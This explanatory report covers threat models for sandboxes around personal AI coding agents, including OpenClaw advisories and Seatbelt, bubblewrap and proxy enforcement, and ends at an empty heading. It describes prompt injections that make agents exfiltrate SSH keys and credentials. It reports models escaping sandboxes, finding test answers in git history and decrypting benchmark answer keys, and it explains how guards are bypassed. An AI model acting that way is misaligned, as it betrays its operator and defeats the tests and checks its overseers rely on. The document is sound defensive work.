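# What a personal AI agent sandbox should protect against: accidents, manipulated models and attackers already on the machine

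## What a personal agent sandbox is and whom it may face

A personal agent is an AI model that runs commands, edits files and uses accounts for one person, on that person's computer. Programmers use such agents to write and test software, through tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and some people now also want to give agents access to their mail, calendars and notes. The operator is the person who owns and configures the agent and whose permissions it uses. Since an agent can delete or leak whatever its operator can, many operators run it inside an agent sandbox, a set of limits on the files and network that the agent's commands can reach. The operating system usually enforces these limits.

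People who build personal agent sandboxes disagree about which threats a sandbox should protect against. A limit that prevents careless deletions might not stop a model that an outsider has tricked, and one that contains the tricked model might not stop malware already running in the operator's account. The threats that a sandbox for one person's computer should cover depend on how the agent gets its powers.

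### From the model's request to the running command

The model acts on the computer only by requesting tools, which carry out the actions, as the University of Vermont explains in its guidance on Claude Code. Suppose the operator asks for a failing test to be fixed. A program on the laptop sends the model the request and the files that seem relevant. The model's reply names a tool, such as one that edits a file or passes a command to the shell (the program that carries out typed commands). The local program then checks the request against its permission rules. In Claude Code's Manual mode, it asks the operator before it edits a file or runs anything beyond a set of read-only commands. In auto mode, now the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions, a separate model reviews the action instead, according to Anthropic. If the action is approved, the program carries it out and returns the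 output to the model, and the cycle repeats.

A command that the agent runs normally has every permission of the operator's account. On Linux, each running program has a numeric user ID, which the kernel, the core of the operating system, uses to decide which files the program may open. Linux man-pages' *credentials(7)* explains that a program started by another gets a copy of its ID. The operator's terminal runs under her ID, so the agent does too, and so does every test script or package manager that the agent launches. The kernel's check does not distinguish between what she typed and what the agent did. The essay *Your coding agent has your keys* compares this to lending a babysitter a house key that also opens the home office and the drawer with the passports.

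Commands can also inherit secrets from the agent. Many developers keep passwords and access tokens in environment variables, named values that a program passes to each program it starts. Any command the agent launches therefore receives them all, even if the agent never looks at them. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* lists this among the threats it was built to block. A small coding agent called oy-cli removes variables whose names contain words like "token" or "secret" before it opens a shell. Its commands still run with the user's permissions, so its *Security Policy* describes it as "a local coding assistant, not a sandbox".

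Asking for approval does not reduce these permissions. Van Rooijen (2026), in *Securing (personal) AI Agents*, calls approval prompts soft protections because the agent's process already has the power to take any action the operator can approve. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks before its file tools go outside the folder where it started, but Anthropic acknowledges that a shell command the operator approves "can still write anywhere your user account can".

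Only a limit imposed from outside the agent narrows the access it inherits, and products differ in whether they turn one on by default. Codex runs local commands in a sandbox under its default permissions, and the programs those commands start inherit the same limits, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*. Claude Code's sandbox is off until the operator turns it on, so installing the agent does not confine it to the project. A lecture at UT Austin asks students to find the flaw in assuming that an installed agent is already confined this way. When on, Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. By default, those commands can write to the project folder and a few other places, but Anthropic warns that they can read almost the entire computer, including credential files. The agent's built-in file tools run outside the sandbox and follow permission rules instead, so blocking a file for sandboxed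 commands does not block it for the tool that reads files.

### The example laptop

The example from here on is a developer's laptop. She uses a single everyday account without administrator rights and types a separate password to install system software. Her agent's workspace, the folder she allows it to change, is a project folder with a second copy on a hosting service. The same disk holds the family photos. Their only other copy is on an external backup drive, which is usually plugged in and which her account can write to. Her home folder contains an SSH key, which is a login key for other machines, in an ordinary file with no passphrase. It also contains a cloud token, a string of characters that lets any program holding it rent servers at her expense. Her shell's startup file passes that token to every program she launches from the terminal.

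Without a sandbox, the agent can reach all of this. Its blast radius, the most damage it could do with the access it has, includes both copies of the photos and any machines the SSH key opens. She can download the project again from the hosting service, and she can cancel a stolen token if she finds out in time, but the photos are gone if something wipes both the disk and the drive. She has to worry about disclosure of the key and the token and deletion of the photos, and a protection against one may be useless against the other.

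### Threat models, guardrails and security boundaries

A threat model states what is being protected, from whom, and under which assumptions. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), which people writing internet standards work from, describes a threat model by the capabilities an attacker is assumed to have. The model identifies the threats of concern and explicitly rules others out of scope, since nearly every system falls to an attacker with enough dedication and resources. The guidelines' own model for the internet assumes that the attacker has almost complete control of the network but that the computers at either end are not compromised. The guidelines call it "extraordinarily difficult" to protect an exchange when one of those computers is compromised, but add that a good design can still limit the damage. People who argue about agents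 tend to quote only one of these two points.

A scope statement is the part of a tool's documentation that lists which threats the tool claims to stop and which it does not. The open-source wrapper claude-sandbox, which confines Claude Code inside a development container, has a good one. Its *Threat model* defines the adversary as an attack carried in input the developer did not write, and expressly excludes the developer as an adversary. The project set this scope before it designed any defence. According to claude-sandbox's *A credential-isolation tool, not a general-purpose sandbox* (2026), a promise to contain arbitrary code would have gone well beyond what the technique could deliver and would have drawn bug reports about threats the tool never claimed to stop.

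Two kinds of protection appear in such statements, and readers easily confuse them. A guardrail is a check that makes harmful actions less likely but isn't guaranteed to stop someone determined to get past it. For example, a confirmation prompt before a computer empties the trash can prevent an accidental deletion, but anyone who wants the files gone can click Yes. A security boundary is a separation between levels of trust that the maker promises to defend and repair. Separate accounts on a family computer are a common example. Microsoft lists the separation between users as a Windows security boundary, which means that one user should not be able to read or alter another's data without authorisation, and any way around that is a defect in Windows. Microsoft also uses the list to help decide which flaws to patch.

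Product documentation does not follow this distinction. Claude Code's documentation uses the term "working directory boundary" for a prompt, which is a guardrail in the sense used here. Enforcement by the operating system does not by itself make something a boundary, because its maker must also commit to treating it as one. Microsoft treats a Windows component as a boundary only if the company has named it as one.

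Enforcement still matters a great deal. OpenAI describes two layers in Codex, a sandbox mode that determines what commands can technically do and an approval policy that determines when the agent must ask. Approval comes before a command runs and is based largely on the command's text. The operating system's limit applies to the running program and holds "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests", as Anthropic puts it. A developer who approves a command to run the tests also approves whatever the test scripts contain, which she probably hasn't read recently.

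### Five sources of harm

In order of increasing power, the laptop may face an operator's mistake, a model's mistake, a manipulated model, a same-user attacker and an attacker with administrator rights. (Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* groups threats more coarsely into user misuse, model misbehavior and external attackers.) Without added protection, all of them except the administrator can reach the same files, which are those the developer's account can open. Further down the list, the harm is better targeted and meets fewer obstacles.

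A slip is a harmful action that nobody intended. The most familiar slips are the operator's own, as when the developer asks the agent to clear out old builds but names the wrong folder, or approves a command she hasn't understood. She would stop if she noticed the mistake. But van Rooijen points out that an agent's built-in tools change the real files immediately, with no preview or trash bin, so she can lose her photos through one mistaken instruction.

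A model slips when it gets a reasonable request wrong. According to the software company VirtusLab, some developers have reported that their agents deleted the wrong directory, including home folders, and others that their agents found cloud credentials and started servers without permission. Such slips rank above the operator's because the model can be resourceful in getting around obstacles. Anthropic has seen its own models "helpfully" escape a sandbox to finish a task. Its engineers observe that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. This behavior involves no malice, but it already strains any guardrail that works only when the model doesn't look for a way around it.

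A manipulated model acts on an outsider's instructions, usually after a prompt injection, in which the model reads text from the outsider and follows it as an instruction. The outsider needs no access to the laptop. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* describes an attacker who hides instructions in a bug report on a public project, which a developer's agent reads when she asks it to fix the bug. On the example laptop, the hidden text could make the agent read the SSH key and the cloud token and send both off the machine. This is hard to spot because reading files and using the network are both ordinary in programming. NanoClaw's *Security model*, written for an agent that takes messages from chat platforms, assumes that prompt injection will eventually succeed, because no model reliably distinguishes its operator's instructions from an attacker's. The outsider is still limited, because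 the model may refuse or misunderstand him and he has only the tools that the session offers.

A same-user attacker doesn't need to act through the agent. This is a person or program that can already run commands with the operator's own account permissions, such as someone at an unlocked computer or malicious code inside a software package. The second case is realistic, since Anthropic says the typical Claude Code user installs packages from untrusted sources several times a week. Security engineers say such an attacker "already has shell access", meaning that they can do anything the agent could do for them. They can copy the SSH key without tricking the model or answering a prompt. They also don't need to escape the sandbox, because it contains only the agent's commands and theirs start outside it.

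File permissions do not stop an attacker who is using the operator's account. On Linux, Claude Code stores its login tokens in a file that only that account can open, so he can read them. He can also rewrite the agent's settings. Claude Code's sandbox blocks the agent's own commands from editing those settings, because a command that could edit them could grant itself permissions, but the sandbox does not restrict programs running outside it. A similar limit applies to agent-aws, a tool that restricts agents to read-only access to Amazon's cloud. Its *Threat model* acknowledges that a determined developer could trivially bypass every layer with her own credentials.

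A manipulated model can lead to a same-user attacker, so the two threats are less separate than a ranked list suggests. VirtusLab notes that development tools run code straight from the project folder, such as build scripts and the small programs that git starts automatically. If an unconfined agent alters one of these, the developer will later run the altered code herself, after the session has ended and with no model involved. The outsider who manipulated the model then has code running as the user. A sandbox maker who excludes same-user attackers therefore still has to consider whether the agent could create one.

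An attacker with administrator rights can do all of this in every account and can also remove the protections themselves. Microsoft acknowledges that administrators control a Windows machine's security and can disable its security features and uninstall its updates. They can also change the access rights on other users' files at any time, according to ADMIN Magazine's *Security boundaries in Windows*, so a separate account for the agent would not keep them out. The safeguards in claude-sandbox are meant to survive software updates and stray edits to settings, not to resist someone with the owner's control of the machine.

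### Four views on scope

Builders and critics of these tools take four positions on how much of that list a personal sandbox should cover. Some would guard against accidents and openly declare an attacker already inside the user's account out of scope. Others count the manipulated model as an attacker, because outsiders write so much of what it reads, and want limits that hold whatever the model tries. A third, more drastic position is to give the agent its own account or machine, so that it no longer inherits the user's permissions. A fourth group would build partial defences even against code already running as the user, arguing that slower, smaller or more noticeable thefts do less harm.

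## The case for guarding against accidents and excluding the local attacker

Under the narrowest of the four views, a personal sandbox should guard against accidents and openly exclude an attacker who already runs code as the operator. Jeffrey Emanuel started dcg, the *destructive_command_guard*, on this basis. A coding agent calls dcg before each shell command, and it blocks any command that matches its list of known ways to destroy work, such as discarding changes not yet saved to the project's history. According to its documentation, dcg is designed for an agent that is "well-intentioned but fallible", and a determined attacker can get around it.

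This can sound like an excuse for weak engineering, but there is a serious argument behind it:

1. A same-user attacker can change the tool's settings, replace its program and read the same files as the operator.
2. A check that runs with the operator's permissions depends on things he can alter, and he can often act without triggering it.
3. Such a check therefore can't promise to stop him.
4. Makers shouldn't make promises they can't keep.
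5. The same check can still stop most slips, because nobody is trying to steer a slip past it.

If all five hold, the maker should promise help with accidents and put the same-user attacker out of scope.

Premise 1 is nearly true of the example laptop. The developer's everyday account has no administrator rights, so if she uses her installation password to put dcg in a system folder, an attacker in her account can't overwrite it. But the entry that makes Claude Code call dcg is in a settings file in her home folder, which the attacker can edit. Claude Code itself can also drop the entry when it rewrites the file, according to dcg's documentation, so dcg offers a check that warns the operator if the entry is missing when she opens a terminal.

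Premise 2 probably matters more in practice, because most attackers would not need to bypass the guard. Only an agent's commands go through dcg, so a malicious package can copy the SSH key without being checked.

Premise 4 concerns both honesty and how people act on a promise. If the developer believes that her guard stops malware, she has less reason to put a passphrase on the key or unplug the backup drive. Some makers promise more than dcg does. For example, omamori, a macOS guard that also intercepts destructive commands, comes with the claim that AI agents "cannot disable or bypass its protection". But an agent without a sandbox has all the operator's permissions, so premises 1 and 2 apply to it as much as to malware. Omamori may well be harder to disable than similar tools, but no guard that runs in the operator's own account can guarantee that an agent won't disable or bypass it.

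### The browser makers' precedent

Browser makers excluded local attackers before personal agents came along. Security researchers sometimes report that they can take over Chrome by planting a malicious library where the browser will load it, or by changing the device's configuration. Chromium's *Chrome Security FAQ* places these reports outside Chrome's threat model because "nothing Chrome can do would provide a serious guarantee of defense" against someone who has logged in as the user or can run software with that account's privileges. Such an attacker can alter the browser's program files, change which program starts when the user types a command, and send himself any of the user's data. The same exclusion applies to an infected machine, because even a remote attacker's code runs as the user and can do anything the user can.

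The claim is about guarantees, and Chromium still advises users to protect themselves by encrypting the disk, locking the screen, giving each person who shares the computer a separate account and letting the browser store fewer passwords. The operating system handles the first three, and it can enforce separations that a browser can't.

The team behind Microsoft's Edge browser makes the same distinction. Edge encrypts the passwords it saves, but Microsoft's *Browser Security Bugs that Aren't* describes this as a deterrent and not a hard boundary, because on Windows an ordinary program can run code inside the browser and collect the passwords as Edge decrypts them. People who favour partial defences think such a deterrent is still worth having.

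Raymond Chen, who has worked on Windows for more than 30 years, offers a way to test such reports in *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway* (2023). The hatchway is the barrier that the attacker is not supposed to have crossed yet. Chen asks who the attacker is, who the victim is, and what the attacker has gained.

Chen's example is a report about a configuration file in a user's own folder. Anyone who adds a certain entry to the file can choose a command that a program will run the next time the user starts it. But only that user or an administrator can edit the file, so either the user is attacking herself or an administrator is attacking a user, which administrators can always do, and neither gains any access they didn't already have. He points out that someone with that much access could have made the account run their own program directly, without looking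 for an obscure configuration file that might never be used.

Researchers sometimes object that attackers often do get this far. In Microsoft's *Reporting on what you could do*, another of Chen's posts, a finder argues that nearly all malware obtains administrator rights as one of its first steps. Chen replies that how easily it does so is irrelevant, because an administrator can turn off any defence the program sets up. The same reasoning applies to a guard in the operator's account. Frequent attacks are a good reason to want some protection, but they don't make this guard effective.

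Chen's test still treats the flaw that lets an attacker in as a vulnerability. In a later post under the same title, Chen (2024) considers a report that an attacker could hijack a program by overwriting one value in its memory. Chen argues that an attacker who can write anywhere in a program's memory already controls it, and that the flaw to fix is in whichever component gave him that ability. In the comments, he agrees that Windows has plenty of defence in depth, but he calls these measures secondary because they reduce the impact of a vulnerability and Microsoft still fixes the vulnerability itself.

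### OpenClaw's trust model

OpenClaw is a personal assistant that people message through chat services, and it can run commands on their machines. A central program, the gateway, receives the messages and applies the rules on what agents may do. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* allows one trust boundary per gateway, so a gateway can serve either a single operator or a team whose members trust each other. Anyone who can message an agent with tools can direct it to use them. People who don't trust each other need separate gateways, preferably under separate operating system accounts or on separate machines.

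OpenClaw treats anyone who can edit the gateway's settings and stored state as a trusted operator. On the example laptop those files would sit in the developer's home folder, so malware running in her account would be a trusted operator too. "Trusted" has its security meaning here, which is that OpenClaw depends on whoever can edit those files, whether or not they deserve it. This is the same answer Chen gives about the configuration file, but written down before anyone sends the report.

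OpenClaw's approvals follow the same logic. Its maintainers call them "guardrails for operator intent" and designed them to ensure that the command that runs is the one the operator approved. An approval covers the exact command, the folder it runs in and the environment variables set for it. If the command runs a script, OpenClaw also tries to tie the approval to that file, and refuses to run it if the file changes before the command runs. These checks help when an agent rewrites a script while the developer is still looking at the prompt. They do nothing against malware in her account because, according to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, the list of commands that need no prompt is a local file in the same state folder. The maintainers promise only that approvals reduce the risk of accidental execution.

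OpenClaw's approval settings are harder to defend than its exclusion of the local attacker. For a trusted single operator, OpenClaw by default runs commands on the host without asking. The maintainers describe this as an intentional choice about user experience, and constant prompts do disrupt the user's work. But a maker that leaves attackers out of scope has only protection against accidents left to offer, and approval prompts can't catch accidents when they are turned off.

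The trust model still leaves many reports in scope. One OpenClaw advisory (GitLab, *GHSA-vqvg-86cc-cg83*, 2026) describes a failure to check that people had administrator permission within the gateway before they used chat commands to change the list of permitted senders or actions. The maintainers rated the flaw medium and called it real, noting that it required no access to the host and no tampering with trusted local files. In terms of Chen's questions, the attacker was a logged-in caller with limited permissions who gained a power OpenClaw had meant to withhold.

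### Why an incomplete guard still has value

No list of destructive commands can be complete. The *Hermes Agent Security Policy*, from Nous Research, explains that the shell is a full programming language, so there are endless ways to write a deletion. Nous Research still uses such a list in Hermes, its personal agent, which asks the operator before running a command that looks destructive. The policy describes this check as a way to catch a cooperative model's mistakes.

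Some invented figures show why this is reasonable. Suppose 100 ordinary commands can destroy the developer's work and her guard's list covers 95 of them. If her agent runs each of the 100 by accident equally often, the guard stops 95% of the accidents. An attacker who has read the list, which anyone can do with an open-source tool, uses one of the other five and succeeds on the first attempt. An attacker who hasn't read it can keep guessing. If he picks one of the 100 at random each time, he has a 5% chance of succeeding on the first attempt, a better than even chance by the fourteenth and about a 90% chance by the forty-fifth.

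Counting slips can mislead, because some do more damage than others. If one of the five missing commands wipes the backup drive, a guard that stops 95% of slips could still fail to prevent most of the expected damage. A list should therefore start with what the operator can't recover, which on this laptop means the photos. By default, dcg blocks forced deletion of whole folders anywhere outside the temporary directories, which covers many of the ways to lose the photos. It also blocks forced uploads that overwrite a project's history on the hosting service, which is useful because the developer is relying on the hosted copy as her backup.

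What a guard should do when it can't classify a command also depends on whether dangerous commands arise by chance or through an attacker's search. If dcg can't finish its analysis within 200 milliseconds, it lets the command through, on the grounds that blocking legitimate work disrupts people more than missing a dangerous command. This is defensible for accidents, because a mistaken command will seldom also be the rare one that overwhelms the analysis, but an attacker can craft a command that does both. The documentation is less convincing when it also describes a "zero false negatives philosophy", which puts never allowing a dangerous command first, because a tool that allows everything it doesn't recognise will miss some dangerous commands. Anthropic chose the opposite default for Claude Code's Manual mode, which means more prompts for the operator.

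Capable models make accidents harder to distinguish from deliberate searches for a way around the guard. A model that hits a block while trying to finish a task may look for another way to do the same thing, as Anthropic has seen its own models do with sandboxes. The 95% figure then no longer applies, because the model is trying alternatives until one works. A model can also get past the guard without trying to. dcg doesn't look inside scripts, so it misses a deletion that the model has put in one, and the documentation warns that a model running in Codex can get past the guard by writing scripts.

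dcg's main answer to this is to explain itself. Each block comes with a reason and often a safer alternative, such as setting uncommitted changes aside before a reset. An agent that only wanted to finish the task then has a harmless way to do so. Explaining a refusal to an attacker would be foolish, but for a cooperative agent it may be the most useful part of the guard. It fails when the agent regards the safer command as a detour.

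Chromium has a sensible rule for lists that will always have gaps. Chrome's Safe Browsing feature warns users about known malicious sites. Chromium treats it as a security bug if a listed site gets past the warning without any action by the user, but not if a malicious site is missing from the list. Chrome also has a list of sensitive folders that it won't open to websites. That list is meant to stop users from granting access by accident, so Chromium doesn't treat a missing folder as a security bug either. A guard for agents could adopt the Safe Browsing rule unchanged. Its maker would have to provide the operator with a fix whenever a listed command ran in its listed form, and would treat gaps in the list as ordinary suggestions for improvement.

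### When the owner is the adversary

The person most likely to deliberately bypass a personal sandbox is its owner, for example when she is in a hurry and the guard blocks a command she wants to run.

Chrome has a version of this problem when companies set policies for their employees' browsers. The Chromium project generally doesn't count an employee's bypass of these policies as a security bug, because it treats actions by the local user as local attacks. A bypass may still be a security bug on ChromeOS, the operating system built around Chrome, because the browser works closely enough with the operating system to offer stronger guarantees. The employee is the adversary in both cases, but on ChromeOS the policy has a layer beneath it that the employee doesn't control.

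Claude Code also lets an organisation set rules centrally. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* describes a deny rule set this way as absolute, meaning users can't lift it. But Claude Code enforces the rule inside its own process, so the rule limits what the agent's tools may open and doesn't stop an employee from opening the same file in a text editor.

On a personal laptop there is no employer, and the owner has both the right and the means to remove whatever she installed. claude-sandbox therefore aims its enforcement at accidental exposure. By default, it blocks Claude from reaching other machines on the internal network, and Claude won't start if a component needed for the block is missing. This keeps the owner from losing the protection without noticing, though she can still turn it off with one setting. Nous Research likewise doesn't accept vulnerability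 reports about settings meant to disable a protection, because disabling it is, in the words of its policy, "the flag's job".

An easy override probably also keeps people from uninstalling the guard. dcg lets the operator allow a blocked command for a day, or add a permanent exception with her reason for it. But an unconfined agent with a terminal can usually type the same commands she can. A tool can reasonably let its owner override it while preventing the model from doing so, but it can't reliably prevent this while the model's commands run with all of her permissions.

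### Where the argument stops

This reasoning assumes code with the operator's full rights, but a program can run in her session, on her behalf, without them. In Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, the operating system by default stops the agent's terminal commands from writing outside the project or using the network. A command under these limits can't edit a guard's settings in the home folder or replace its program, so premise 1 doesn't hold for it and the conclusion no longer follows. The commands also can't write to the project's git folder, where they could plant code that later runs outside the sandbox. The agent can ask the user to relax some of the other limits temporarily, but it can't ask for write access to that folder.

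A process can also have the operator's full access in one respect and not in another. By default, Claude Code's sandbox restricts writing far more than reading. A sandboxed command can't delete the photos, as a same-user attacker could. But it can still read the SSH key, and then only the network limits prevent it from sending the key to an outsider.

Scope should therefore depend on what the operating system confines. Nous Research's *secure hermes on a work machine* lists several places where Hermes can run commands. Running them directly on the host provides no isolation, while a Docker container, which gives programs their own restricted view of the system, is the security boundary. If a command inside the container reaches the operator's files on the host, it has escaped, and the Hermes policy treats that as a vulnerability, whereas a command run directly on the host is allowed to reach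 those files. The container confines only what the agent does through its shell and file tools. Plug-ins run in the agent's own process, which stays on the host unless the operator puts the whole agent in a sandbox.

Browser makers respect this limit too. Chromium may treat it as a valid vulnerability if an attacker already on the machine can use Chrome or its updater to gain higher privileges. The Edge team describes a case in which the browser briefly stored an installer in the Downloads folder, where a file that a website had made the user download could interfere with it. Planting a library on one's own computer isn't an attack, but this file could come from a website, so the team accepted that Edge had been wrong to use that folder.

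Chen's questions give a different answer for agents once the attacker is an outsider. Suppose the developer's unconfined agent reads a bug report written by a stranger and then makes the same edit as in Chen's example, to a settings file in her home folder. The stranger is the attacker and the developer is the victim. He could previously only post text on a public website, but now he can influence what runs on her laptop. Unlike the attacker in Chen's example, he started outside the hatchway and got in through the agent.

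Chromium makes much the same distinction for Chrome's own AI features. Tricking a user into pasting a malicious prompt does not cross a security boundary, because Chrome trusts what its user enters. If content on a web page causes the AI to leak information or take an unintended action, Chromium may treat it as a security issue and asks researchers to report it. OpenClaw's maintainers are stricter, and close reports of prompt injection that don't also get past a policy, a login or a sandbox. But they don't trust the model as they trust the operator, and the advisory *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (OSV, 2026) describes the model as "not a trusted principal".

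## The case for treating a manipulated model as an attacker

People who want a wider scope point first to an outsider who uses prompt injection to act with the developer's permissions. This outsider gains access he didn't already have, unlike the local attacker whom Chromium and Chen exclude from scope.

Zed describes a developer on an open-source project who asks her agent to review a change proposed by a stranger. The change includes a new version of AGENTS.md, the project's file of standing instructions for agents, with an instruction to upload one of her secret keys to the stranger's server. Zed says this has already happened. The developer did nothing wrong, since reviewing strangers' changes is a normal part of running an open-source project.

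A guard against accidents can work as designed and still fail against a manipulated model, because an outsider can steer the model toward anything the guard's list leaves out. Zed has long let users block terminal commands that match a pattern. Its engineers say such rules work well as guidelines for a well-aligned agent but "fall over instantly" against an even slightly sophisticated attacker, because there are too many other ways to run the same program. When designing the sandbox, they therefore asked whether an attacker could cause a failure rather than whether it was likely in practice.

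OpenClaw accepts much of this, although it excludes the local attacker. Its maintainers advise operators to decide first who can talk to the agent, then where it can act, and to consider the model last. They use this order because they assume that someone can manipulate the model, and they want to limit the damage if that happens. They close reports that show only prompt injection because the design already assumes the model can be manipulated, so another way to do it doesn't give them anything to fix.

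### Three types of risk and a case between them

Anthropic sorts the risks of its agents by whether the harm starts with the user, the model or an external attacker. In user misuse, the user directs the agent to do something harmful, out of malice or carelessness, such as bypassing an annoying check or running a destructive command the user doesn't understand. In model misbehaviour, the agent takes a harmful action that no one asked for. External attackers work through tools, files or the network, and their methods include prompt injection and conventional attacks on the software around the model.

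A limit on what the agent can reach works regardless of the type of risk. Anthropic's engineers point out that credentials can't leak from the sandbox if they never enter it, whether the cause is a user, an inventive model or an attacker. Similarly, a write limit that stops a manipulated model from changing the developer's photos also stops a confused one. Training, instructions and classifiers (models that judge whether an action looks harmful) only affect what the agent tends to do. The broad protection from access limits is probably the best argument for treating a manipulated model as an attacker, because it doesn't depend on attacks being common.

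A sandbox doesn't replace a guard like dcg, though. The agent has to be able to change the workspace, so the sandbox will let it throw away a day's unsaved work there, which is one of the accidents dcg was written to block.

Capable models that work around obstacles unprompted fall somewhere between an accident and an attack. Besides the sandbox escapes, Anthropic has seen Claude models search a project's git history for the answers to a coding test. Others worked out which benchmark they were taking and decrypted its answer key. Anthropic's scheme classes this as model misbehaviour because no outsider was involved, but the models looked for gaps as an attacker would.

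A model trying to finish the developer's task has no use for her SSH key unless the task seems to need a login, while a manipulated model may look for the key right away. An unmanipulated model will usually do less damage. But a maker that promises protection against accidents should expect users to count a wiped folder as an accident, even if the model got around a block to wipe it. The maker can keep that promise only by setting a limit the model can't get around.

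### The February 2026 exercise

In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher playing the attacker in an internal exercise emailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it. The email looked like ordinary collaboration, and the prompt read like routine task instructions. One of the setup steps was to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. The employee pasted the prompt into Claude Code. Anthropic ran it 25 times, and Claude sent out the credentials 24 times.

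All 25 runs used the same prompt, so the result shows how reliably one well-made attack worked, not how often attacks succeed in general. The result is still serious because most of the usual protections had nothing to detect. Anthropic's defences in the model check for actions that depart from what the user wants, and here the instructions came from the user. The company says a human contractor given the same script would have done the same thing. An approval prompt would have gone to the same user, who had just pasted the instructions and trusted their source. A guard against destructive commands wouldn't have been triggered either, since reading a file and making a web request destroy nothing.

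Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment work in this situation. A file limit can put the credentials out of reach, so there is nothing to send. An egress control, which limits where programs may send data over the network, can block the upload whatever the user or the model intended. Neither control depends on detecting that the prompt is malicious.

On the developer's laptop, a file limit or an egress control alone may not be enough. A file limit would protect her SSH key but not the cloud token, which every command receives as an environment variable. To protect the token, she would have to block the network or have the token removed before each command runs. Claude Code's sandbox can remove variables, but Anthropic provides no built-in list of variables to remove, so she has to name the token herself. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* warns that without file limits, a manipulated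 agent could tamper with the system to regain blocked network access, for example by changing a file that an unrestricted program later runs.

The exercise also falls into two of Anthropic's categories, because an external attacker worked through a careless user. Chromium would consider it out of scope for Chrome because the user entered the prompt herself. The maker of a personal agent could take the same position and still stop the theft, because a sandbox applies the same limits whether the user pasted the instructions or they were hidden in a web page.

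The prompt remained a hazard after the exercise. When staff shared it on Anthropic's internal Slack, someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The team added a marker string to the thread so they would notice if an agent read the text.

### How OpenClaw's list of forbidden settings failed

OpenClaw agents can change the gateway's settings through a tool reserved for the gateway's owner. The owner may legitimately want this, for instance to have the agent switch models. But the model operates the tool, so text from an outsider can influence what it changes. OpenClaw therefore added a guard that compared each setting in a request with a list of protected ones, refused the change if it found a match, and otherwise allowed it. An accepted change could survive a restart.

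The maintainers kept the list by hand, and it fell behind as OpenClaw gained settings. In April 2026, GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw* (2026) disclosed that the list omitted several settings that only the operator should control, including those for the sandbox, plug-ins and the gateway's login. A manipulated model could have changed them. The maintainers extended the list in version 2026.4.20 and blocked some indirect ways to edit these settings.

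In May, the GitHub Advisory Database published a second advisory about the same guard, *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026), the one that calls the model "not a trusted principal". The list still left out settings that affected how commands run, where credentials go and what the operator's policies allow. In version 2026.4.23, the maintainers replaced the list of what the model may not change with a short list of what it may change, mainly some prompt and model settings and the rules on when the agent needs a mention before it replies. OpenClaw now rejects all other changes before the request reaches the gateway.

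The two kinds of list differ in what happens when OpenClaw's developers add a sensitive setting and forget to update the list. If it lists forbidden settings, a manipulated model can change the new one, and perhaps nobody notices until a researcher reports it or an attacker uses it. If it lists permitted settings, the model can't change the new one. Developers can still forget to permit a harmless setting, but users report that quickly because it stops the agent from doing something useful.

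A protection fails open if the action goes ahead when the protection can't run or reach a decision, and fails closed if the action stops. The old guard failed open for any setting its authors hadn't considered. dcg also fails open when it runs out of time to analyse a command.

By Chen's test this was a vulnerability because an outsider could gain lasting control over settings he couldn't change before, even though the operator may change any setting. The April advisory rated the flaw medium because it didn't let strangers into the gateway. The May advisory rated it high, even though only the owner could use the tool, because this guard was OpenClaw's explicit boundary between model and operator.

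The repaired guard still covers only one route to the settings. By default, OpenClaw runs commands on the host without asking, so a manipulated model could presumably edit the settings files from the shell without using the guarded tool. The short list restricts an agent only if a sandbox or a restricted set of tools keeps it away from those files.

### How a process sandbox enforces its limits

A process sandbox is a set of limits that the operating system applies to a running program. When the model requests a command, the agent's local program turns its settings into a policy that specifies which folders the command may read or change and what it may connect to, then runs the command under that policy. If the command attempts something the policy forbids, the operating system blocks it and returns an error, however the model phrased the request.

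On macOS, Claude Code, Codex and Zed all use Seatbelt, the system's built-in sandboxing framework. Codex and Zed start the command through Apple's sandbox-exec program, which applies a profile of what the command may do. On Linux, all three use a small program called bubblewrap, which relies on namespaces, a kernel feature that gives a program its own view of part of the system. Bubblewrap creates a view of the disk in which, for example, everything except the workspace is read-only, and starts the command inside it.

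Bubblewrap starts with an empty filesystem, so even the simplest command fails because its own program file isn't there. Sandbox makers therefore have to make some files visible. The easiest choice is to expose the whole disk as read-only, which keeps compilers and package managers working but also lets the command read the user's SSH key.

Namespaces leave some gaps that other kernel features can close. For example, a sandboxed command could use a Unix socket, which connects programs on the same machine, to get an unrestricted program to act for it. On Linux, Claude Code can block these sockets with seccomp, which filters a program's requests to the kernel, but this filter is an optional extra. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists seccomp as part of Codex's default Linux sandbox.

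A sandbox's limits pass from each program to the programs it starts, so they also cover whatever a test script launches. A guard that reads only the command's text can't cover those programs, which is the main technical reason supporters of the second view prefer a sandbox.

A developer usually wants a command to reach some sites and not others, so Claude Code's sandbox uses a proxy, a program that passes traffic on. The proxy runs outside the sandbox and checks the name of each requested site against a list of allowed domains. The command itself has no direct route to the network. On Linux it runs in a network namespace with no outside connection, and on macOS Seatbelt by default blocks every connection except the one to the proxy. A program that ignores the proxy can't connect, even to a site on the list. This breaks plain SSH and most database tools, but it also stops a hostile program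 from getting around the list by ignoring the proxy.

Programs could bypass OpenAI's first network block for Codex on Windows. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* describes a prototype that didn't need administrator rights. It changed environment variables so that common tools would send their traffic to a dead end, and put dummy versions of some programs ahead of the real ones. This stopped much ordinary traffic, but Wiesen calls it "only advisory" because a program could ignore the variables and open a connection itself. Malicious code would be designed to do this, and many legitimate programs would do it simply because of how they were written.

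The team wanted to use the Windows firewall, but could not apply a rule only to the agent's commands while they ran as the real user. The current version needs administrator rights once, creates two local accounts for Codex's commands, and blocks outgoing traffic for one of them. The prototype was a guardrail in this report's terms, and making it withstand hostile code required running the commands under a different account.

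### What an allowed domain permits

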